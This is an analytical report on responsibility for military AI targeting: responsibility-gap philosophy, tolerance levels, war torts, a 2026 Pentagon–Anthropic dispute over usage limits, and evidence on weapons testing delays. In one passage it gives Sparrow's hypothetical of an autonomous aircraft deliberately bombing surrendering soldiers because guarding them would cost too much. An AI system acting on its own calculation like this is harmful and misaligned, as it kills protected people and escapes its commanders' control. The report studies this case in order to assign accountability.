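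Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the early hours of 21 November. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding. The United States and Russia can each still veto a binding text, and Løvold thinks states that want one will now have to pursue it outside the convention.

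## The case that responsibility goes missing or lies with builders and buyers

Some philosophers think that being in command does not make someone responsible for an attack unless she could also control the harm and knew enough to foresee it. They argue that with software that learns, there may be nobody who had both the control and the knowledge. Other writers look for responsibility earlier, among the people who built the weapon, tested it and decided it was good enough to buy.

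### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with the operating manual, which gives the operator control over a machine by telling him what it will do. If the machine works as described and still harms somebody, the operator is responsible. If it doesn't work as described, the manufacturer is.

Nobody can write an accurate manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from its own camera which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't send it there, and the programmer's code was sound. The vehicle chose its path using what it had learned since landing. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make some mistakes, so the programmer cannot remove them all beforehand. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines and will have to change its moral and legal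 practice instead.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and reached a harsher conclusion. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument has six steps:

1. A just war requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. The dead deserve that much respect, and their families deserve an explanation.
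2. A person can fairly answer only for what he or she could control or predict.
3. The programmers could do neither, because the weapon acts on its own experience as well as its original code.
4. The commander gave the weapon its orders, but those orders did not determine its choice of target.
5. The machine cannot answer for anything, because that would require the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
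6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too young to answer for what they do. An army could declare the commanding officer responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would be unjust to the officer.

The argument is weaker for the systems that armies are buying now. Sparrow himself treats the autonomous weapons of 2007 like long-range artillery, where whoever orders the shot accepts the risk that it may go astray. The hypothetical Tally program has no goals of its own, and if its model stays fixed between updates, the Army can test the version that troops will use. But its developers can't say in advance how it will label a particular building, so they lack some of the knowledge needed to hold them responsible. AI agents whose memory changes their behavior are closer to Matthias's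 Mars vehicle.

Some of the problem remains even when a human approves every shot. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to label other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the label is wrong. An officer who relies on Tally's rankings is in much the same position.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Somebody is blamed after most real accidents, but Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that it is often the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who had little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

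One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. The aircraft crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

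Elish's most useful point for procurement is that regulators certify an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, an autopilot that hands over in the middle of an emergency has not failed, so any failure must be the pilot's. The Army could easily do the same with Tally by approving the program on condition that an officer checks every ranking. The approval would then already allow for wrong rankings, and the official failure would be the officer's failure to catch them.

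The operators in these cases did make serious mistakes, as Elish accepts. She relies on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer. The story became public only after months of inquiry, so the press did not have to guess at the cause.

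### Who decides how often a weapon may fail

Simpson and Müller (2015) give the account most relevant to procurement in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They deny that Sparrow's responsibility gap could exist for weapons. They argue that adults who arm children are responsible for what the children do, because it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it. For the same reason, generals and ministers who deploy a machine that isn't good enough are responsible for what it does.

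Simpson and Müller borrow a model from civil engineering for machines that are good enough but still fail sometimes. Before anyone builds a bridge, somebody decides what it must withstand, such as vehicles of up to 5 tons for 100 years. They call this required reliability the "tolerance level". Setting it is partly a moral judgment, because it means weighing the cost of a stronger bridge against the harm of a collapse and considering who would suffer.

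If the bridge collapses, the standard helps show who was at fault. If an overweight 7-ton truck was crossing it, the driver was at fault. If the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer was at fault, and probably the inspector too. If the legal standard was too low and the engineer had no reason to know that, the public was at fault. But if the bridge met a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroyed it, nobody was at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

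With some products, a single failure does not show whether they meet the standard. Simpson and Müller imagine a rule that the malaria drug mefloquine may cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. A regulator can check compliance only by looking at the rate across all patients. If the drug meets the rule, its maker may still owe a patient who hallucinates compensation but does not deserve blame, because nobody required a safer drug.

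Public authorities would similarly set a tolerance for a weapon's attacks on non-combatants and license the weapon only after thorough testing. Engineers would have to build it to that standard, and commanders to use it only in the conditions for which the standard was set. If the tolerance were one non-combatant attacked for every 100 combatants and the weapon met it, nobody would be to blame for the resulting non-combatant deaths. Simpson and Müller accept this result, though they call such deaths tragic.

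They set two conditions on the tolerance, and whichever is stricter applies. The weapon must pose less risk to enemy non-combatants than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows.

One objection is that an army with such weapons protects its own soldiers by shifting risk onto foreign civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing policies for an imaginary population of 20 million. They take the first two policies from the philosopher James Lenman.

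| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but makes a million people five times less safe, which most people would find unfair. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons are like G if they meet the first condition, because soldiers on one side and civilians on the other both face less risk than before.

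This works only if the comparison includes the number of attacks. Suppose an army without Tally makes 50 strikes a day and hits a protected building in 2% of them, or one a day. With Tally it makes 200 strikes a day and hits a protected building in 1% of them, or two a day. Civilians are in more danger even though the error rate has halved. A tolerance written as a failure rate per strike would not account for this. Simpson and Müller also concede that such weapons might make governments too willing to go to war, which their two conditions do not address.

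Matthias had already rejected statistics as an answer. He wrote that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a lift won't make errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for them. An official who accepts a 1% failure rate can foresee that Tally will get some clinics wrong, though Matthias is right that she can't foresee which. Accepting that rate anyway seems enough to make her answer for the decision.

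### Tally with and without a stated limit

An Army official signs a rule that Tally may mistake at most 1% of protected buildings for military ones when trained officers use it over towns. She chooses 1% because the Army's own analysts make this mistake 2% of the time and she believes no available program can do better than 1%. Testers show Tally 300 protected buildings, and it mistakes none of them for military ones.

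Some months later, Tally ranks a clinic as a command post. The officer makes every check his training requires, accepts the ranking, and shells kill the patients. Investigators examine Tally's record on 2,000 protected buildings. The table shows where moral blame would probably fall, which may differ from criminal guilt.

| What the investigators find | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| 16 mistakes (0.8%) | Nobody, though the government may owe compensation |
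| 50 mistakes (2.5%), after the vendor changed the model without telling the Army | The vendor |
| 50 mistakes, because the testers chose only easy buildings | The test agency |
| 50 mistakes, mostly in mountain villages that the rule did not cover | The commander who used Tally there |
| 16 mistakes, but the official ignored a rival program that would have made four | The official who set the limit |

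The conclusion in the first row will seem cold to the patients' families. It is the only one in which nobody is to blame. The investigators can reach it only because somebody wrote down a limit and the Army kept a record to compare with it.

Now suppose the Barrier Removal Board waives the test and nobody sets a limit. After the same strike, the vendor has broken no promise about accuracy, the commander has not exceeded any stated conditions, and no tester has signed anything. Investigators can still count Tally's mistakes, but they have no agreed figure to judge them by.

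Sparrow says that if a manufacturer discloses that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle anyway. If the weapon was never tested, there may be no measured failure rate to disclose.

Simpson and Müller hold that public authorities have a duty to set a tolerance and test against it, and are to blame for the resulting deaths if they fail to do so without a good excuse. On this view there is no gap here, and the blame falls mainly on the board's members, to whom the law of war barely applies.

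How much blame they deserve depends on Tally's true failure rate, which nobody has measured. If later tests show that it fails 3% of the time, the chance that it would have got through 300 trials without a mistake is 0.97³⁰⁰, or about one in 10,000, so the skipped test would almost certainly have exposed the problem. If the true rate is 0.5%, Tally was good enough to field, and a fair test would probably not have saved the patients. The board would still have risked their lives by skipping the test, but that decision would have done little to cause their deaths. Board members would have an obvious reason not to ask for the later tests, since the results could add to their blame.

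### Whether commanders have enough control after all

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that Matthias and Sparrow look for the wrong kind of control. He says a person controls an outcome if it would reliably happen when she gives a certain order and would reliably not happen when she doesn't. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone controls whether people in the area are at risk from it, because they are at risk only if she sends it, even though she doesn't control which vehicle it attacks. Commanders have long answered for human soldiers on a similar basis.

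Himmelreich claims only that this control is part of what makes a commander responsible, and only when she has a real choice about using the weapon. He sets aside the question of what she needs to know, which is the main difficulty when nobody has told her that a test was waived. She decides whether her brigade uses Tally, but she thinks somebody has measured the risk she is accepting. The board may also have control in Himmelreich's sense, if Tally can reach her only with the board's waiver. Unlike her, the board knows that the test did not take place.

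He also points out that philosophers find similar gaps in organisations, which can make decisions that no single member is responsible for. He doubts that such gaps are always a moral problem. If he is right, a responsibility gap is a poor reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular, though an army might still want to close a gap it could easily have avoided.

Other critics think there was never a responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a 2017 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects Sparrow's argument, and a blog post drawn from it, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long had doctrines for holding people responsible when they direct others to do harm. One of these, command responsibility,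 is little help here because it requires a crime by a human subordinate.

### Dividing responsibility in advance

Another answer is to share responsibility among everyone who controlled part of the risk. Tally's developers chose its training data, Army officials decided whether to test it and how many mistakes to allow, and the commander decided where to use it. The danger is that when many people contribute to a failure, each can blame somebody else, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the "problem of many hands." Sharing responsibility is therefore more likely to work if each person knows beforehand what they will have to answer for.

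Goussac and Boulanin (2026) see the purchase as the best time to settle this. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, their report for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, they point out that a contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular failures. They want governments to tell suppliers publicly what error rates are acceptable, how to test for them and what records to keep. A contract that stated an acceptable error rate would give investigators much the same benchmark as Simpson and Müller's tolerance.

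Buyers would also have to ask whether they need AI for the task at all, and be able to check a supplier's claims independently. Goussac and Boulanin reviewed policy documents and research, held a workshop and interviewed officials, but found it difficult to establish how governments that are speeding up procurement carry out their promises about responsible AI. So there is little evidence yet on how well the researchers' proposals would work.

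Faster buying can also scatter these duties. SIPRI warns that letting individual units buy their own AI may reduce bureaucracy but leave nobody who understands the technology to review the purchase. Argüello (2026), in a policy brief for the NPSGlobal Foundation, recommends mapping a system's whole life cycle to show who controls each decision, what evidence exists and which institution is responsible. Such a map for Tally would have to include the board's waiver, so the commander could see it.

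Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, would rather have one person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for everything a weapon does, which they call a "blank check". Sparrow's worry about unfairness is weaker if that person volunteers. The January strategy does not ask the accountable leaders of the Pentagon's lead AI projects to answer for deaths. A blank check would mean little if the signer faced no consequences.

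### Payment without proof of fault

All these proposals still require somebody to work out who did what. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) argues that the state should pay the victims even if nobody can establish this. An autonomous weapon could destroy a village without anyone having the guilty state of mind that a war crime requires. Crootof opposes extending war crimes to cover negligence because she thinks convicting people for a machine's unpredictable actions would be unjust and would weaken international criminal law.

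A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of war for which a state is responsible. She would make states strictly liable for war torts involving autonomous weapons, so they would pay whether or not anyone was careless. She argues that carelessness in the design, manufacture or use of such a weapon would be nearly impossible to prove, and that without proof the victims would go uncompensated. Strict liability would also give governments a reason to use these weapons less often as well as more carefully.

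States already sometimes pay compensation without admitting fault. After an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 people, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million. Crootof thinks governments might accept liability more readily if doing so did not label them criminals.

Crootof's 2016 rule for autonomous weapons would cover Tally only once the Army let it direct drones. A later article, also called *War Torts*, would make states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts of war too, which would cover the clinic either way. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) prefers a permanent system to separate bodies for each war, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, because separate bodies help only some victims.

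Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate* that making states pay for lawful attacks would probably upset the balance of interests in the law of armed conflict. Abraham (2023), in *Frameworks for Accountability*, thinks lawyers can draw on domestic tort law but must adapt it to war. Enforcement would also be difficult. Crootof suggests a special tribunal, but governments would have to agree to create it and accept its judgments.

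War torts would do less to change how armies buy AI. If a general government fund paid the compensation, the officials who waived Tally's test would lose nothing. Charging the payment to the programme's own budget would give them a reason to consider the cost of a failure before granting the next waiver. Either way, the patients' families would not have to wait while investigators tried to find out whether anyone had set a limit.

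## The dispute between the Pentagon and AI companies over limits on use

The company that trains an AI model often learns of its faults before the military that buys it. If the company thinks the model is too unreliable for some task, it can warn the buyer, refuse the sale or offer a contract that forbids the task. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, clashed over two such prohibitions. The dispute raised the questions of whether a vendor may limit how a military uses its product, and who would be responsible for the result if the military ignored the limits.

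### How a contract term became a national security dispute

The fullest public account of the negotiations is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which quotes the emails and describes the meetings.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. AI vendors commonly have usage policies, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic's policy was looser for the Pentagon than for its ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It apparently also allowed software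 that recommends targets to a person, since Central Command used Claude through Maven against Iran.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the vendor's usage policy.

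Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

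Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

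Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March and was the first for an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

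According to a Lawfare article, Congress passed the older of the two laws behind the designation after a foreign intelligence service got into classified Pentagon networks with malware on a USB drive. Michael made the case for applying it to Anthropic in a four-page memo. He argued that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation, that its terms amounted to an "operational veto", and that it had become more hostile in the press. Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

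Pentagon regulations assign this kind of risk assessment to the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating with the company. His post also oversees the lead AI projects, so the official who most wants a model may also judge its maker's objections.

### The two court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, which the company distinguished in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

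In California, Lin suspended the ban and the first designation on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the decision "a disgrace", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law aimed at covert sabotage.

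Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The government's lawyers stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could shut a model down remotely, which the evidence did not support, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin found no reason to expect this, and noted that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version before approving it.

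That testing provides stronger evidence that the model has not been sabotaged than that it is fit for combat. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models, which is not the same as a trial with troops and a mock enemy. An Anthropic executive gave this description of the testing, but the government did not dispute it.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the second designation and reached the opposite result. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused in April to suspend the designation. The judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports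 that the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, finding "ample support" for it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

Differences between the laws may explain part of the disagreement. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the appeals court applied, refers to "any person". Critics still think the appeals court stretched the Act. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The technology industry association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision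 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), argues that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors less certain of their legal position.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from purchases that the 2018 Act covers. Lin's ruling blocks the broader ban, which applied to other agencies and to contractors' private business with Anthropic, although Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

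The courts disagree about what the Pentagon may do, beyond declining to buy, to a vendor that won't drop its limits on use. The Pentagon's freedom to refuse a model with limits attached is not at issue in either case. Lin wrote that it is free to choose its vendors, and Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could simply not buy Claude (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

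### Whether the vendor or the government should decide

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. The Pentagon also makes a practical argument. Michael told the court that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. A commander can't reasonably do that during a battle. A commander using models from eight vendors might also have to keep track of eight lists of forbidden uses.

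Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a tool troops depend on.

According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, these limits would have restricted it very little. The best explanation for its strong opposition is that it objected to any vendor having a veto, however narrow.

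Leaving the limits on autonomous weapons to the law would in practice leave many of them to the Pentagon, which wrote most of the American rules on these weapons and can rewrite them. This weakens the argument that the law should set the limits.

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its models. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military operations. Anthropic later said that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. The argument is stronger now that the Pentagon has fewer testers, because a commander may get no warning except the maker's.

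This argument supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Telling a tank from a tractor is a technical problem, so tests can show whether Claude does it reliably, and the limit could end once a model passed them. How much surveillance a government should carry out is mainly a political question, on which an AI company has no special authority. Anthropic can fairly reply that nobody has to sell a product for a purpose they think is wrong. That is a good reason to turn down a contract, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude.

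The limits were also hard to enforce. Because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, it would have had to trust the Pentagon to obey them.

### What an "any lawful use" clause does to responsibility

Suppose the Army builds Tally on a commercial model and plans to let it direct attack drones. The model's maker has found that it often mistakes clinics for command posts at night. The Army uses Tally at night anyway, and a drone hits a clinic. The table shows who would probably bear the moral blame under two kinds of contract.

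| What happened beforehand | The contract forbids use in autonomous weapons | The contract allows any lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| The maker told the Army about the fault | The Army, which also broke the contract | The Army, which accepted a known risk |
| The maker hid the fault | Both, because the Army ignored the ban | Mainly the maker |
| Nobody had tested the model at night | The Army | The Army, and the maker too if it had promised to run the test |

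The clause changes who is to blame less than either side's rhetoric suggests. If the Army knows about the fault, it is responsible under both contracts. But a ban is much harder to overlook than a warning deep in a technical document. Someone in the Army has to renegotiate the contract or break it, and either decision leaves a record.

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government, instead of the maker, decides whether the model suits the task, how much testing is enough, how closely people will supervise the system and whether the use is legal. The word "lawful" gives limited protection. Using a model that is known to confuse clinics with command posts could breach the duty to take precautions, which would put that use outside the clause. But government lawyers would make that judgment first, and the maker might never hear of it. A use can also be lawful even if the Pentagon skipped a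 test that was required by its own policy but not by law.

Even with the clause, the maker must keep its other promises. It has to deliver the model it described, and it could face a fraud claim if it knowingly lied about what the model can do. The rest of the contract, including any warranty, determines whether the maker must hand over its test results, report faults it finds later or help to fix them. A careful buyer would require all three, because otherwise the government takes over the decision without the knowledge needed to make it.

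The Army also has to tell the maker about failures in the field, because a maker that cannot see how the Army uses its model will not learn about them otherwise. The maker may have less reason to look for faults in uses it can't forbid, since a record of known problems could embarrass it later. But the defence that American courts give military contractors depends partly on warning the government about known dangers, so a maker that stays silent about them risks losing that defence.

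### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Extracts from the agreement that OpenAI later published allow use for all lawful purposes and bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

This limit is much narrower than Anthropic's. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the contract might well allow an autonomous weapon that passed senior review. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. That could matter now that the White House has ordered a rewrite of the directive.

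OpenAI may have had more practical control than Anthropic. It said it would run its models only in the cloud and manage its own safety filters, which can block a request as it arrives. Anthropic's limit on the Pentagon was only a contract term. In an internal message, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He apologised for the message after it leaked.

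The full contracts of the vendors that the Pentagon approved in May for its most secret networks do not appear to be public. It is therefore hard to know whether those companies negotiated their own limits or what they agreed to disclose. Having eight approved vendors instead of one makes it easier for the Pentagon to walk away from a vendor whose terms it dislikes. It also weakens the case for punishing such a vendor, because troops no longer depend on a single supplier.

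### The "pattern of conduct" rule in NSPM-11

In June the White House gave agencies a simpler way to drop a vendor. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on national security AI, directs them to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agencies may end a contract for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault and usually means paying for work already done.

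The Council on Foreign Relations noted that most readers saw this as a response to Anthropic. Breaking Defense described the message to industry as "Uncle Sam wants you — unless you’re Anthropic". It also noted that the memorandum's one-year waivers could allow the use of Claude Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the National Security Agency was already using.

The memorandum's text is less clear than these readings suggest. Its policies do not mention usage policies or "any lawful use." The closest passage directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that troops depend on. An agency could argue that a contractual ban prevents use. A vendor could reply that a ban it has no technical means to enforce prevents nothing, and that refusing one contract term is not a repeated pattern. The memorandum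 does not define the phrase. It also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a vendor would have to rely on its contract or the Constitution.

The same policies require military AI to be reliable and controllable. A company that says its model is too unreliable for autonomous weapons helps an agency meet that requirement, but it might worry that repeated warnings would count as a pattern. An agency could remove this worry by stating in its contracts that reporting a fault never counts against the vendor.

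The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that, under the ban on disabling models, a company can no longer withdraw a model from military use on its own authority. This protects troops who might otherwise lose a tool in the middle of a fight. But if Tally's maker discovered that a new version was mistaking clinics for command posts, it would have to persuade an official to withdraw the model, and the memorandum sets no deadline for the official to respond.

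## What testing costs in time and what skipping it has cost

Hegseth's AI strategy lists testing among the "blockers" that keep new systems from the troops. Defenders of testing reply that repairing a weapon after fielding takes longer than testing it first. Officials usually record why a programme ran late, which provides decent evidence of how much delay testing causes. Evidence of what happens when programmes skip tests comes mostly from a few well-known cases.

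### Why weapons programmes run late

The largest study is *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), by the test office (DOT&E). It examined 115 programmes that had slipped by at least six months, out of the 320 then under the office's oversight. The longest delay was 15 years. Most programmes had several causes of delay, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of delay | Programmes | Share of the 115 |
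|---|---|---|
| Tests found that the system did not perform well enough | 87 | 76% |
| Problems with funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Problems with manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Problems carrying out the tests, such as missing ships or targets | 26 | 23% |

Only the last row covers delays from testing itself, and all 26 programmes in it had at least one other cause of delay. Sixteen of them were Navy programmes, often delayed because the ships or targets the Navy needed were not available.

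A smaller review from 2011 had similar findings. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, commissioned it to examine 40 major programmes with significant delays. ExecutiveGov reported that testing had delayed seven of them, and the test office's director wrote in a memo that testing was not the main cause of delay in any.

Time spent testing is easy to confuse with time spent fixing what the tests find. Suppose the Army runs operational tests on Tally, the hypothetical targeting program, for a month and learns that it mistakes clinics for command posts at night. Engineers take five months to fix the problem, and a second test takes another month. Tally reaches the troops seven months later than it would have without testing, but only two of those months were spent on tests. If the Army had waived the first test, the troops would have received the faulty version. Whether the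 other five months count as a delay caused by testing depends on whether the troops would have been better off with that version.

In 17 of the 115 programmes, developmental testing missed the performance problems and operational testing found them. The faster buying routes reduce operational testing more than any other check.

The test office had a stake in these findings. Inside Defense noted at the time that the study could help the office's supporters in Congress in an expected fight over its independence. A more serious weakness is that the study measures delay against each programme's own schedule. A programme that planned two years of testing and finished on time would not count as delayed, but people who want faster fielding object to those two years as well. The totals also count causes, not months, so they can't show how much time each cause added.

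A late production decision doesn't always leave troops waiting. The decision on full production of the Reaper drone came more than seven years late, but the delay did not affect deliveries. The Army likewise kept buying Patriot PAC-3 missiles after a 2002 test showed that the system fell short of some key requirements. The following year, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

### How often the test office holds programmes up

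GAO, which has less at stake, asked the armed services to name the programmes where they had clashed badly with the test office. According to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), the services, which had every reason to mention their worst experiences, named 42 of the 454 programmes that the office oversaw between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, or about 9%. Over the same period the office approved 620 test plans and strategies and rejected 14.

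The auditors studied ten of the disputes closely and thought the test office had raised valid concerns in all ten. Seven had limited effects on cost or schedule. The other three were expensive or threatened long delays:

- The office wanted the Navy to fire missiles at an uncrewed ship carrying a new destroyer's radar and combat system, since a crewed ship would be too dangerous to use. Preliminary estimates put the extra cost at $320 million to $470 million.
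- It wanted better equipment for testing the F-35 fighter against modern electronic warfare, which also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.
- It wanted the Navy to set off explosives near the new aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* before the ship's first deployment, to see what would break. The Navy feared a delay of one to six months.

The Navy eventually carried out the carrier's explosive trials in 2021. By then, problems with the ship's own technology, including the lifts that carry bombs to the flight deck, had delayed it for years.

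Operational testing averaged about 1% of a programme's total cost in a sample of 78 programmes that the test office examined in 2011. But the expense comes late in development, when little money is left, and a programme manager may have no room in that year's budget for an extra test. Service officials also complained to GAO about slow approvals and about senior test officials who rejected plans that their own staff had agreed to. These complaints are reasonable, and the Pentagon could address them without waiving any tests.

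All of these figures are for conventional weapons under the older rules, and most of those weapons took many years to develop. The same months of testing would matter far more for an AI model that the vendor will soon replace.

### What slows AI purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), released in April, is the closest thing to a study of delay in buying AI. The auditors reviewed 13 purchases by four federal agencies. Four were at the Pentagon: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, targeting software for an Army combat vehicle, and an Army project to build and test AI. They read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials, including some at a fifth agency, the Commerce Department. Officials at all five agencies named the same six obstacles:

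- too few data scientists, software engineers and other experts;
- uncertainty over who owns the data and the intellectual property;
- slow contracting procedures;
- difficulty defining what they wanted and writing it into a contract;
- difficulty deciding how to test AI before and after buying it;
- unpredictable prices.

Contracting clearly slowed some purchases. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that awarding a conventional contract could take two years, and that approval alone could take up to a year. When it came to testing, the officials complained instead that they didn't know which methods to use, partly because AI systems vary so much that no universal test exists. Removing test requirements would not help them with that problem.

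Some of the purchases also show that buying quickly can make testing harder. The Federal Emergency Management Agency needed software to help communities plan for disasters, and would have missed its deadlines if it had used a new contract. The agency used an existing contract instead, and found that it could not require the vendor to test the software after the purchase.

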